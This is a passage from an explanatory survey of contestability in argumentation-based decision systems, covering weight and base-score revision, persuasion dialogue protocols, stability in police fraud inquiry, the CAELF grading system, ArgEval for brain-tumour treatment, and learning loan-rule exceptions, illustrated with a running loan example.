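
### Tests of the algorithm

Yin and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with roughly as many edges as arguments, as in many recommender systems. They generated 100 graphs of each size and used three semantics. The algorithm reached the target every time, in at most four attempts. Mean runtimes were under 1.5 seconds and medians under 0.12 seconds.

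The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution was certain to exist. Some problems were also trivial. Given the edge probability, about 13% of the graphs should contain no edge into the disputed argument. In those graphs, the argument's strength can take only one value, which is already the target.

The second test used denser, layered graphs that resemble small neural networks, the largest with 65 arguments and up to 904 edges. The search again succeeded on every graph, and only one needed a second attempt. Mean runtimes rose with density, reaching at most 12.5 seconds. These results show that the search works well on graphs of realistic size. No users took part, so neither test establishes whether people would recognise the resulting weights as their own.

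### Many settings for the same score

Yin and colleagues note that different weights can often produce the same strength. In Jo's case, any weights for which *u*(1 − 0.9*w*) = 0.1 give a strength of exactly 0.46. The table compares two such settings with the one the algorithm found. The last column shows the result of applying each setting to an applicant who has career breaks but no excuse.

| Setting | What it implies | Jo | Applicant with no excuse |
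|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 1, *w* = 1 | Breaks matter, but parental leave excuses them | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| *u* = 0.1, *w* = 0 | Breaks hardly matter, and parental leave is irrelevant | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *u* = 0.76, *w* = 0.99 | Breaks matter somewhat less, and parental leave excuses them | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Jo argued only that parental leave is a good excuse. The algorithm gave that excuse almost full weight, but it also made career breaks count for less, because both changes raised the score. Yin and colleagues suggest user studies to find out which kinds of solution people prefer. A simpler safeguard would be to let Jo say which edges are in dispute and to hold the others fixed. If only *w* can change, the first setting is the only exact solution.

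### Changing the base scores instead

Other researchers keep the edges fixed and look for changes to base scores. One version of the problem is to find base scores that give an argument a chosen strength, and another is to find base scores that put all the arguments in a chosen order. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin et al., 2026) generalises both. The user specifies an order for some of the arguments, and only the base scores of arguments in a given "mutable" set may change. In the paper's credit example, the bank accepts an application if the argument for acceptance ends up stronger than the argument for rejection, and the question is which intermediate scores would have to change.

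They measure a revision by adding up the changes to the base scores, and prefer smaller totals. In Jo's graph before *c* is added, the smallest revision that lifts *a* to 0.46 raises *a*'s base score from 0.5 to about 0.68 and lowers *b*'s from 0.8 to about 0.32. The total change is 0.66, while lowering *b* alone would take 0.72. As with edge weights, the smallest revision combines two claims, and Jo might have evidence for only one of them. The first is that Jo's job is a better reason to lend than the bank thought, and the second is that the career breaks are a weaker reason not to.

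Sometimes no revision can produce the desired ranking. If no mutable argument has a path to the arguments being ranked, changing the scores has no effect on those arguments. Under common semantics, the order of two arguments with the same attackers and supporters also cannot be reversed unless the base score of at least one can change.

Kampik and colleagues tested a gradient-based search on layered random graphs, 100 for each of four structures. The search had to put either three or eight output arguments in a specified order.

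| Base scores that could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 0–3% |
| Intermediate layers only | 24–87% |
| All layers | 99–100% |

The intermediate-layer success rates were 83% and 87% with three outputs, but 33% and 24% with eight. A failure may mean that no solution existed or that the search did not find one. On graphs guaranteed to have a solution, the search always succeeded.

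The 100% success rates for edge weights should be read in light of these results, because those tests allowed every weight to change and used a target known to be attainable. An applicant who may dispute only the inputs is closer to the first row, although reversing one decision is easier than putting eight outputs in order. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because when every score can change there is always a trivial solution, which is to set all the reasons to zero and give the outputs whatever base scores produce the wanted order.

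### Explaining why a ranking changed

After several changes to a graph, a user may want to know which of them altered the ranking of its arguments. *Explaining Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik and Čyras, 2022) compares the graphs before and after an update and identifies the arguments responsible. A set of changes is a sufficient explanation if those changes alone would have altered the ranking. A sufficient explanation is also counterfactual if undoing only those changes would restore the old ranking.

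Their worked example translates easily into a loan decision. It uses a simpler semantics, which adds supporters' strengths to the base score, subtracts attackers' strengths, and allows values above 1. Jo's job starts at 1. It supports "grant", which also starts at 1, and attacks "refuse", which starts at 5. "Grant" therefore ends at 2 and "refuse" at 4. The bank then makes three changes:

- it raises the job's base score to 2;
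- it adds a guarantee from Jo's sister, with a base score of 3, which attacks "refuse";
- it adds the fact that this sister is also Jo's employer, with a base score of 1, which attacks the job argument and supports the guarantee.

| Changes made | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |
| Only the job's new score | 3 | 3 |
| Only the guarantee | 2 | 1 |
| Only the sister as employer | 1 | 5 |
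| All except the job's new score | 1 | 1 |
| All except the guarantee | 2 | 4 |

The guarantee is a sufficient explanation, and also a counterfactual one because "refuse" wins again without it. The job's new score is sufficient because it alone turns a refusal into a tie, but it is not counterfactual because undoing it does not restore the refusal. The bank can therefore tell Jo that the decision would still be "refuse" without the guarantee.

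Kampik and Čyras prove that such explanations exist whenever the ranking changes. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón show in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2023) that there may be several minimal ones. They also explain how to apply the method to a single argument by adding an unconnected argument as a fixed point of comparison. At a bank with a cut-off of 0.6, this would be a dummy argument with a base score of 0.6.

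This method explains changes after they are made, so it could help a bank audit revisions found by an automatic search. Yin and colleagues warn that someone could use their algorithm to steer outcomes covertly, and they call for ways to track and expose such changes. For example, a bank could quietly lower *w* until Jo's letter no longer made a difference.

### Whether anyone has tested the request

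As with enforcement, finding a solution does not show that the request has merit. The algorithm finds weights that give Jo 0.46, but it would just as easily find weights that return Jo to 0.10 if the bank requested it.

In film recommendation this may not matter much, because users bear the consequences themselves, as Sarah does when choosing between a holiday and a car. But a user who asks for a lower score has said only that the film seems overrated. The algorithm infers that the user cares less about acting or themes, which may be false. The system should at least show the user the new weights for confirmation.

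*Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's preferences instead. A user says, for example, that acting matters more than themes, and the semantics computes the film's score. Battaglia and colleagues distinguish a descriptive use of preferences, which models how people behave, from a normative use, which follows principles of rationality. A model that lets preferences override the arguments may accurately describe someone who accepts everything a favourite source says, regardless of content. Battaglia and colleagues want the normative use, in which the arguments still count. One of their principles is that if a film's acting counts against it and its themes count in its favour, preferring acting to themes should not raise its score. Because users state their preferences rather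 than the result they want, they may get a result they did not want.

The case for requiring the reason before the number is stronger for a loan. If Jo submits a letter and the bank assesses its credibility, the formula may still leave *a* below the cut-off. The assessment is a real test only if the bank scores the letter before working out what score would change the verdict. The numbers also need some meaning outside the graph. A base score of 0.8 for career breaks would be easier to contest if it reflected, say, a measured difference in default rates, because Jo could then challenge the data.

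Another way to test a request is to check whether it fits with other judgements. In their preprint, Yin and colleagues propose future work on finding one set of weights that gives the desired strengths in several cases at once. Suppose the bank agrees that Jo should score 0.46 but insists that an applicant with the same breaks and no excuse should stay at 0.10. The second condition requires *u* = 1, and the first then requires *w* = 1, so the only solution left is the one that matches Jo's argument. Some combinations of requests would have no solution. For example, no weights in this graph could give Jo a lower score than the applicant with no excuse, because parental leave cannot lower a score.

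## Dialogue protocols for raising and answering a challenge

Even if Jo has a good answer to the bank's objection, the bank might ignore the answer, change the subject or keep asking for more proof. A dialogue protocol is a set of rules that specify which moves are legal, what they commit the speaker to, whose turn it is, when the dialogue ends and who wins.

### Moves, commitments and winners

Much work on protocols concerns persuasion, in which a proponent defends a claim and an opponent doubts it. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) uses five types of move. Every move after the first either attacks or surrenders to an earlier move by the other side.

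| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | ask why | concede it | gain the statement |
| Ask why | give an argument for the statement | retract it | no change |
| Argue | ask why a premise holds, or give an argument that defeats this one | concede a premise or the conclusion | gain the premises and conclusion |
| Concede a statement | none | none | gain the statement |
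| Retract a statement | none | none | lose the statement |

Commitments are public positions that a party should defend on request. They can differ from beliefs, as when a suspect who knows he is guilty pleads innocence. A protocol can use commitments to restrict moves, for instance by forbidding a party to ask why a claim holds when it is committed to that claim.

If a dialogue ends only when the opponent concedes the claim or the proponent retracts it, a stubborn party never loses. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, contrasts this with conflict resolution, where a party can lose without giving in, as when a court convicts a suspect who still claims innocence. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, adds a judge who rules on evidence and the burden of proof. An ombudsman could do the same for Jo and the bank.

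The tree of replies shows who is winning at any point, even without a judge. In the 2005 model, a claim, question or argument is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are "out". Otherwise it is out. A move without replies is therefore in, and one can find the status of the first claim by working back from the latest replies. The proponent is winning while that claim is in. Conceding an argument's conclusion counts as surrendering to the argument, but conceding a premise leaves the argument open to other attacks.

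Prakken's protocol for "relevant dialogues" adds two rules. A reply is legal only if an attack at that point in the tree would change the status of the first claim, and the turn passes as soon as the speaker is winning.

### The loan dispute in eight moves

Here Jo is the proponent and the bank the opponent. Nobody retracts anything, so each side's commitments accumulate down the table.

| | Move | Replies to | New commitments | Jo's claim |
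|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jo claims that the bank should grant the loan | – | Jo: grant the loan | in |
| 2 | The bank asks why | 1 | none | out |
| 3 | Jo argues: grant it, since Jo is employed | 2 | Jo: Jo is employed | in |
| 4 | The bank argues: employment is not enough here, since Jo had career breaks | 3 | Bank: employment is not enough here; Jo had career breaks | out |
| 5 | Jo concedes the career breaks | 4 | Jo: Jo had career breaks | out |
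| 6 | Jo argues: the breaks do not count, since they were parental leave | 4 | Jo: the breaks do not count; they were parental leave | in |
| 7 | The bank asks why it should believe that | 6 | none | out |
| 8 | Jo argues: they were parental leave, since the employer confirmed it by letter | 7 | Jo: the employer confirmed it | in |

After move 7, the bank's question has no reply, so that question is in and Jo's argument about parental leave is out. That puts the bank's objection back in, which puts Jo's argument from employment out and leaves the bank's first question unanswered. The claim is therefore out. Move 8 reverses each of these statuses.

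Jo is now winning, but the bank is still committed to the view that employment is not enough, and it has not conceded the loan. It can reply that the leave ended a year before Jo returned to work, or it can question the letter. If it has no reply and will not concede, Jo still wins under the rule about the first claim.

The relevance rule bars moves that would not affect the claim. For example, if Jo retracts the statement about employment and relies on a sister's guarantee instead, the bank cannot use its turn to attack the abandoned argument.

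The rule about turns puts Jo at a disadvantage. Once the bank has raised the career breaks, it is winning, so its turn ends and it can save an objection about low income for later. Prakken also defines a weaker version of relevance that lets a party make several attacks in one turn, all of which the other side must answer to regain the lead. This would suit a customer who has to collect documents, because the bank could state all its objections at the start.

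Prakken proves that the tree agrees with grounded semantics if the dialogue is finite, contains no surrenders, and includes every counterargument that follows from what the parties have said. The proponent is then winning exactly when grounded semantics accepts an argument in the dialogue for the claim, leaving out any arguments whose premises nobody defended. People often miss arguments, however, so Jo could lose a dialogue despite having a winning case. Bank software that searched for missed arguments could reduce this risk if it also looked for those that favour Jo.

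### Burden of proof and critical questions

Some protocols make it too easy to win just by asserting a claim. Prakken discusses one by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in which the parties reason from each other's commitments as well as from their own beliefs. In his example, White believes *q* and "if *q* then *p*", while Black believes "not *q*". When White claims *p*, Black can build the trivial argument "*p*, because *p*" from White's commitment, and has no argument for "not *p*". Black must therefore concede, despite having a good objection to White's only reason. Prakken suggests letting parties reason only from their own beliefs and commitments, or letting them take account of how reliable a source is.

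In Prakken's protocol, an unanswered "why" defeats an argument, so the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a statement. Suppose Jo has no letter and the bank knows nothing about the leave. Jo cannot answer move 7, so the bank refuses the loan. A different protocol might require the bank to accept an applicant's account of a career break unless it has a counterargument. Move 7 would then be illegal, and Jo would win at move 6.

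| Evidence about the leave | Burden on Jo | Burden on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Jo has convincing proof of it | loan | loan |
| Neither side has any | refusal | loan |
| The bank has convincing proof against it | refusal | refusal |

The burden of proof changes the result only when evidence is missing, but this may be common. An employer may have closed down or lost its records. One reasonable approach is to place the burden on whichever side can get the evidence more easily, though a bank would also consider how many applicants might invent a period of leave. Jo and the bank could also share the burden. Jo would sign a statement, and the bank would then have to find evidence against it.

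The choice of who speaks first also assigns a burden. If the bank had to open with the claim that its refusal is justified, Jo could ask why, and the bank would be losing until it gave a reason.

Critical questions, such as those that Atkinson and Bench-Capon list for practical arguments, make these burdens more specific. For an argument based on an employer's letter, they might include:

- Was the writer in a position to know why Jo was away?
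- Is the letter genuine?
- Does another record contradict it?

The protocol must specify whether a question alone suspends the argument or whether the questioner needs evidence. It might require Jo to show that the writer worked in personnel, but require the bank to support an accusation of forgery. If every question suspended the argument, the bank could keep asking indefinitely because, as Prakken notes, a "filibustering" party can always challenge the premises of a new argument. The ban on questioning one's own commitments gives Jo some protection. If the bank has committed itself to the reliability of the employer's records to prove the career breaks, it cannot ask Jo to prove that those records are reliable.

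### When each side has its own graph

Prakken's protocols don't depend on what the parties privately believe. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, give each party a private QBAF and a gradual semantics. In their experiments, a party is for the disputed claim if the claim's strength in that party's QBAF is above 0.5, and against it if the strength is below 0.5.

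The parties also build a shared graph, which at first contains only the disputed claim. They take turns adding attacks or supports from their private graphs and cannot withdraw what they add. The other party must copy each addition into its own graph but chooses the base score of any new argument. The exchange is resolved when both parties take the same position on the claim.

Rago and colleagues' abstract worked example can be read as a loan dispute. The bank and Jo both know of an argument against the loan (career breaks) and one for it (a good payment record). The bank also thinks the breaks were long, which supports the objection. Jo knows that the breaks were parental leave, which attacks the objection, and that the payment record covers ten years, which supports the argument for the loan. Under DF-QuAD, the loan has a strength of 0.336 for the bank and 0.712 for Jo.

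The parties first share the two arguments they both know, and the bank then adds the length of the breaks. On Jo's turn, two arguments remain unused, parental leave with a strength of 0.6 and the ten-year record with 0.5. If the bank accepts Jo's scores, parental leave raises the bank's strength for the loan only to 0.42, while the ten-year record raises it to 0.546 and resolves the dispute. Parental leave is the stronger argument but has less effect here because of its place in the graph.

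The exchange could also have ended with Jo agreeing to the refusal. Jo gave the length of the breaks a base score of 0.2 and still favoured the loan, at 0.648. If Jo had given it a score of 1, Jo's strength for the loan would have fallen to 0.432. The dispute would then count as resolved, although the bank would have learned nothing.

Rago and colleagues simulated exchanges between a system and a user. They generated graphs of 30 arguments, gave each party 15 of them with random base scores, and kept only pairs that disagreed. They ran 1,000 exchanges for each set-up and compared three ways of choosing what to say:

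- A shallow party gives its strongest direct reasons all at once, up to a fixed number.
- A greedy party adds one argument per turn, choosing the strongest that helps its side.
- A counterfactual party adds the argument that it calculates will shift the claim's strength furthest.

The simulated users in the table all had a confirmation bias, which lowered the base scores they gave to new arguments by 0.2. They were silent in the first row and counterfactual in the others. The last two columns follow from the published rates of resolution and persuasion.

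| System | Base score it gives the user's arguments | Resolved | User changed position | System changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to four reasons | – | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

The first row resembles the one-shot explanations that Leofante and colleagues criticise, and it rarely ended the disagreement. Most of the improvement in later rows came from the system changing its own position. As the greedy system gave more credit to the user's arguments, it did this far more often and persuaded the user slightly less often. When both systems gave the user's arguments the same credit, the counterfactual system persuaded more users than the greedy one.

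The simulated disputes had no right answer, so a higher resolution rate does not mean better decisions. A bank that gave every applicant's argument a score of 1 would settle many disputes by approving bad loans. Rago and colleagues call such learning naive. They also assume that both parties are truthful.

### Which question to ask next, and when to stop

A system that decides by asking questions also needs to know when it has asked enough. *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry* (Odekerken, Testerink and Bex, 2019) introduced stability for this purpose. A verdict is stable if no further information can change it. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) connects this to incomplete frameworks, in which some arguments or attacks are uncertain. As with control frameworks, each way of settling the uncertainties is a completion, and the verdict is stable if it is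 the same in every completion.

Suppose the bank knows about Jo's job and career breaks but has three open questions:

- Were the breaks parental leave? If so, this defeats the objection about the breaks.
- Did the leave end a year before Jo returned to work? If so, this defeats the excuse.
- Is Jo's income too low? If so, this defeats the argument for the loan.

These give eight completions, and the bank grants the loan in only one, where the answers are yes, no and no. If the bank asks about income first and finds it too low, the refusal is stable and the bank has no reason to ask about Jo's family life. If the income is high enough, the bank has to ask about the leave. If the breaks were not parental leave, the refusal is again stable, and the date any leave ended no longer matters.

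A question is relevant if settling it could be a necessary part of reaching stability. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends this idea from single arguments to whether a whole set is an extension. It also adds a stricter notion, strong relevance, which applies to uncertainties that must be settled whatever route the inquiry takes. At the start, all three of the bank's questions are relevant but none is strongly relevant, because one bad answer to any of them would decide the outcome. Once the bank knows that Jo's income is sufficient and the breaks were parental leave, the question about dates becomes strongly relevant.

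Checking every completion soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no questions have over a million possible combinations of answers. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, present a faster algorithm that recognises many stable cases. The algorithm is sound, meaning that it never labels an unstable verdict stable, so the system will not stop asking questions too early. It can miss a stable verdict, in which case the system may ask an unnecessary question.

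The Dutch police use these methods in the online fraud system that Borg and Bex studied. Odekerken, Borg and Bex report in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* that the police received about 40,000 complaints of trade fraud a year. The complainant describes in ordinary Dutch what happened, and software extracts facts from the text. If these facts are not enough to decide whether the complainant is a victim of fraud, the system asks further questions.

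*Argumentation-driven Information Extraction* (Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the rules. A case counts as fraud if the complainant paid, the seller did not send the goods, and there was deception. A false location or website is evidence of deception, and non-delivery after a waiting period is evidence that the seller sent nothing. If the complainant never paid, the case cannot count as fraud under these rules, so the system can stop asking questions. If the website is already known to be false, the system need not ask about the location.

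The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) lists three other applications designed for the Dutch police: a dashboard that helps staff classify dishonest web shops, a search system for types of crime, and a flexible to-do list for officers.

A stable verdict can still be wrong because its guarantee, like that of control frameworks, covers only the listed uncertainties. Mailly and Rossit acknowledge that assuming all possible arguments are known is sometimes too strong. A complainant may have been defrauded in a way the rules do not cover, and would then need to be able to add an argument or contest a rule after the questions have ended.

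Complainants would find it hard to rewrite the rules themselves. Scheffers's *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement* reports a focus-group study which found that building such a system is cognitively demanding. Participants had to define legal concepts, choose a level of abstraction and keep the system manageable, and these decisions depended on one another. A protocol could instead let a complainant describe the missing case and leave an expert to draft the rule.

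### Changing the system's position or only the user's

A conversation about a decision can satisfy users without giving them any influence over the decision. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with a mock version of the police fraud tool. The first, with 717 participants, tested explanations of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The researchers conclude that explanations of any form increase trust, perhaps because people see that the government is making an effort.

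According to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier abstract of the same research, every participant received the same recommendation and then chose whether to file a report. Participants could disregard the recommendation but not change it. The experiments therefore show that explanations can persuade people, which would be a problem if the recommendation were wrong. To support contestation, the protocol has to use the user's argument in calculating the verdict.

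*My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes CAELF, an essay-grading system that lets students contest their grades. Two language-model "teaching assistants", one inclined towards praise and the other towards criticism, discuss an essay for two rounds. A "teacher" model turns their points into an argument graph. The system computes the graph's complete extensions, chooses the largest, and uses it to write a grade and feedback. If a student objects, the assistants discuss the objection, and the system adds any new arguments to the graph before the teacher grades the essay again.

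Hong and colleagues tested CAELF on 500 essays. Four human coders, working in pairs, had graded each essay from 0 to 2 on its treatment of the issue, evidence, position and conclusion. The comparison systems were single language models that received the essay and the grading criteria directly. A separate ChatGPT instance played the student in place of real students, with instructions to dispute whatever grade the system gave. The table shows the percentage of correct grades before and after one such challenge.

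| Part of the grade | CAELF | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 48 → 51 | 55 → 43 | 54 → 47 |
| Evidence | 79 → 77 | 66 → 32 | 79 → 44 |
| Position | 67 → 68 | 63 → 44 | 70 → 55 |
| Conclusion | 76 → 63 | 70 → 25 | 80 → 40 |

CAELF runs on GPT-4o mini, so the closest comparison is with GPT-4o mini alone, shown in the second column. Hong and colleagues report that, when challenged, CAELF kept 76% to 92% of its correct grades, against 13% to 39% for GPT-4o mini. It corrected 23% to 58% of its wrong grades, against 18% to 42%. CAELF was therefore much better at resisting mistaken challenges, but less consistently better at accepting justified ones. On conclusions, it corrected 23% of its errors, about the same as GPT-4o.

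However, the published figures are inconsistent. For the issue grade, keeping 80% of the correct grades and correcting 58% of the wrong ones should give an accuracy of about 68% after the challenge, but the reported accuracy is 51%. Most of the other results have similar discrepancies. CAELF is well ahead of GPT-4o mini on either set of figures, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of CAELF's advantage comes from the argument graph. Unlike the comparison systems, CAELF has several models and a discussion as well as a graph, and Hong and colleagues did not test the same discussion without the graph. The simulated student had to object even to correct grades, so many of its challenges had no merit. Real students might object less often and with better reasons.

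The four coders also rated the quality of the feedback from 1 to 5. CAELF averaged 4.9 for readability and 4.3 for factual accuracy, but only 3.3 for helping students reflect on their work. The coders were experienced graders, and students whose challenge to a grade had just failed might rate the feedback differently.

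## Carrying a revision over to later cases

Local contestability would let Jo correct only Jo's own refusal. For the correction to help later applicants too, the bank has to change something their cases share with Jo's, such as a base score, a rule or a set of past decisions.

### What global contestability requires

Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if it has a faithfully interpretable mechanism M, and contesting part of M in one case can produce a revised mechanism M′ that performs better on other cases. The other cases must come from the same distribution as the first, and the researcher must specify the performance metric in advance. For Jo's bank, M might be the lending rules and M′ the same rules with an exception for parental leave.

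A correction that lasts does not necessarily satisfy this definition. If the bank responded to Jo by dropping every objection to career breaks, the change would last, but the bank's lending might get worse. However, the definition requires only that contesting M *can* lead to an improvement, so one helpful edit satisfies it no matter how many other edits would do harm.

The metric also requires correct answers, which a bank may not have because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the bank instead measured agreement with its past decisions, an exception for parental leave would count as a mistake whenever it helped someone similar to an applicant the bank had refused.

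### How ArgEval shares its arguments

The argumentative language models of Freedman and colleagues write a new graph for each claim. ArgEval, the system that Dejl and colleagues built, writes its graphs before it sees any patient. Its test application is glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and it works from four sets of clinical guidelines:

1. A language model reads the guidelines in 67 chunks and lists the treatments they mention. It found 179, from which the researchers kept nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mention.
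2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against recommending it. It gives each argument a base score and a condition that specifies which patients the argument applies to.
3. The model turns the conditions into a form that a program can check. It also compiles a shared list of parameters, such as age, with a description of each.

For each new patient, the model extracts the parameter values from a description of the case. The program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments that depend on the removed ones, and DF-QuAD computes a score from the rest.

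One of the test patients is 85 and has a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The patient scores 90 out of 100 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well someone can carry out daily activities. The general graph for surgery contains these arguments:

| Argument | Base score | Condition | Applies here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: removing the whole tumour improves survival | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score of 70 or more | no |
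| For: surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | no |
| Against: a biopsy is better where removal is unsafe | 0.88 | tumour involves a critical structure, or Karnofsky score below 50 | yes |
| Against: trials found no survival benefit in elderly patients | 0.7 | grade 4 tumour, aged 65 or over | yes |

Surgery's score starts at 0.5. The two remaining arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, which lowers the score to about 0.02.

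A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can correct the values extracted for that patient, which affects nobody else. The doctor can also edit the list of treatments, the general graphs or the parameter descriptions, all of which later patients share. For example, changing an argument's base score affects every patient who meets that argument's condition. The edit is certain to affect the calculation because the graph itself produces the recommendation. There is no such guarantee when a graph only approximates another model.

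### Two edits prompted by one patient

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 short patient descriptions, which cover every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An algorithm labelled each of the nine treatments for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", giving 3,240 labels. An oncologist helped to write the algorithm's rules and reviewed them.

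The main metric is the label match rate, the share of ArgEval's scores that fall in the right range. The range is 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended".

For the 85-year-old patient, one version of ArgEval correctly ranked a 40-gray course of radiotherapy first, with a score of 0.99. But it gave two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a stronger 60-gray course, 0.51 each, above the suitable drug temozolomide at 0.50. The researchers made two corrections.

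They first changed the base scores in the general graph for the 60-gray course. The last three rows of the table follow from the DF-QuAD formula.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four supporting arguments | 0.93, 0.92, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.75 each |
| Two attacking arguments | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| Combined support | 0.9999 | 0.9961 |
| Combined attack | 0.9700 | 0.9970 |
| Score of the 60-gray course | 0.515 | 0.4995 |

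The attacking arguments concern elderly patients, so their conditions limit which later cases the correction affects. For a younger patient who meets only the conditions of the four supporting arguments, the score would still be 0.998 after the edit.

The second correction concerned surgery. The graph already contained the right objections, but the language model had not inferred that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers added this information to two parameter descriptions, and the score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

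After both corrections, all nine of this patient's scores matched their labels, up from seven. Across all the vignettes, the label match rate rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a net gain of about 251 labels. A separate measure of how well ArgEval ranked the treatments rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775.

This meets the definition of global contestability because a challenge to one patient's recommendations improved those for others. But the researchers chose the patient and the edits, and deliberately used a version of ArgEval with moderate performance, which left room for improvement. They did not test edits by other doctors, so the result does not show how often a correction would help.

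A correction also carries over easily between the vignettes. A third of them involve the thalamus, so the new parameter descriptions are relevant to 120 patients. Each vignette is paired with another that differs only in the patient's sex, which the researchers included as an irrelevant detail. Because the labels come from rules, the same mistake recurs wherever the relevant facts do. Real patients vary more, so a correction would probably apply to fewer of them and need more exceptions.

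The correction about the thalamus is also better justified, because it states a medical fact that explains why the old recommendation was wrong. The new base scores move the 60-gray course just below the cut-off, but nobody has given a reason why four different arguments should each be worth exactly 0.75. This kind of adjustment scores well on the metric because the metric's ranges overlap. If the end points count, a system that gave every treatment a score of 0.5 would match every label. The ranking measure avoids this problem, and it improved by much less.

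Sharing arguments also spreads errors. The label match rate ranged from 0.4432 to 0.8818 across the unedited versions of ArgEval, and Dejl and colleagues suggest that this is because any fault in a general graph affects every patient. When they gave the same language model the guidelines and asked it directly for scores, the match rate was 0.8775, only about three labels short of the edited ArgEval. Unlike this simpler method, ArgEval lets doctors inspect and correct its reasoning. It also takes less computation, as even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the simpler method.

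### Learning an exception from Jo's challenge

In ArgEval, a person has to decide how to generalise a correction. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), in *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims*, let an algorithm do this. They use ABA Learning, which learns the rules of an assumption-based framework from background facts and examples of right and wrong conclusions. Their running example has four loan applicants:

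| Applicant | Employed | On leave | Maternity | Decision in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia | yes | no | no | loan |
| Bob | yes | yes | no | refusal |
| Jo | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Diana | no | no | yes | none |

From Claudia's loan and Bob's refusal, the system learns two rules:

- loan ← employed, no breaks
- breaks ← on leave

"No breaks" is an assumption, and its contrary is "breaks". The rules refuse Jo, who contests the decision. The system could add Jo's loan to the examples and learn everything again, which De Angelis and colleagues call redress from scratch. Incremental redress keeps the learnt rules and makes them open to exceptions:

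1. The system adds an assumption to the second rule, which becomes "breaks ← on leave, ordinary leave". The contrary of the new assumption is "exceptional leave".
2. It records Jo as an exception: "exceptional leave ← the applicant is Jo".
3. It replaces Jo's name with a fact about Jo: "exceptional leave ← maternity".

The rules now give Jo the loan and still refuse Bob. Diana would not get a loan because she is not employed.

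The third step turns the decision about Jo into a general policy, and it depends on Bob's example. Jo is also employed and on leave, so the system could have tried either of those facts as the exception. But both are true of Bob, so either exception would give him a loan that, according to the examples, he should not have. Without Bob's example, the system could make an exception for everyone on leave, which would make the second rule useless.

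### What the theorems guarantee

De Angelis and colleagues count a framework as contested if no stable extension gives the result a challenger wants along with the right results for all the earlier examples. They prove four things about redress:

- After a redress, at least one stable extension gives every result that the challengers wanted and every result in the earlier examples.
- Incremental redress is possible exactly when redress from scratch is possible.
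- If their algorithm succeeds, the rules it adds do not name any individual.
- If redress is possible, a variant of the algorithm always finds one, but its rules may name individuals.

The first guarantee concerns credulous acceptance, so a bank that required sceptical acceptance might still refuse Jo if the new rules had several stable extensions. The last guarantee allows an exception that applies only to Jo, which would be a local correction written as a rule.

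None of the theorems covers applicants outside the examples. De Angelis and colleagues note that incremental redress and redress from scratch may produce frameworks with different stable extensions. Both frameworks would give the correct outcomes for Claudia, Bob and Jo, but they might give different outcomes for the next applicant.

### Faster redress, but unknown accuracy

The experiments used six standard datasets. For each one, the researchers learnt rules from 90% of the examples and then added ten randomly chosen new examples, one at a time. They compared how long incremental redress took with how long it took to learn everything again. The table gives times in milliseconds and separates the runs in which incremental redress changed the number of rules from those in which it did not.

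| Dataset | Starting examples | Runs that changed the number of rules | Time for those runs | Time for the other runs | Time to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute inflammation | 109 | 1 | 7 | 2–4 | 31–41 |
| Autism | 635 | 5 | 905–1,144 | 44–47 | 14,427–15,329 |
| Breast cancer | 616 | 2 | 418–430 | 35–37 | 8,749–9,318 |
| Chess endgames | 2,877 | 3 | 1,189–1,711 | 106–111 | 41,985–42,910 |
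| Mushrooms | 1,801 | 3 | 11,338–11,680 | 279–300 | 469,676–579,530 |
| Voting | 210 | 2 | 70–185 | 10–12 | 663–707 |

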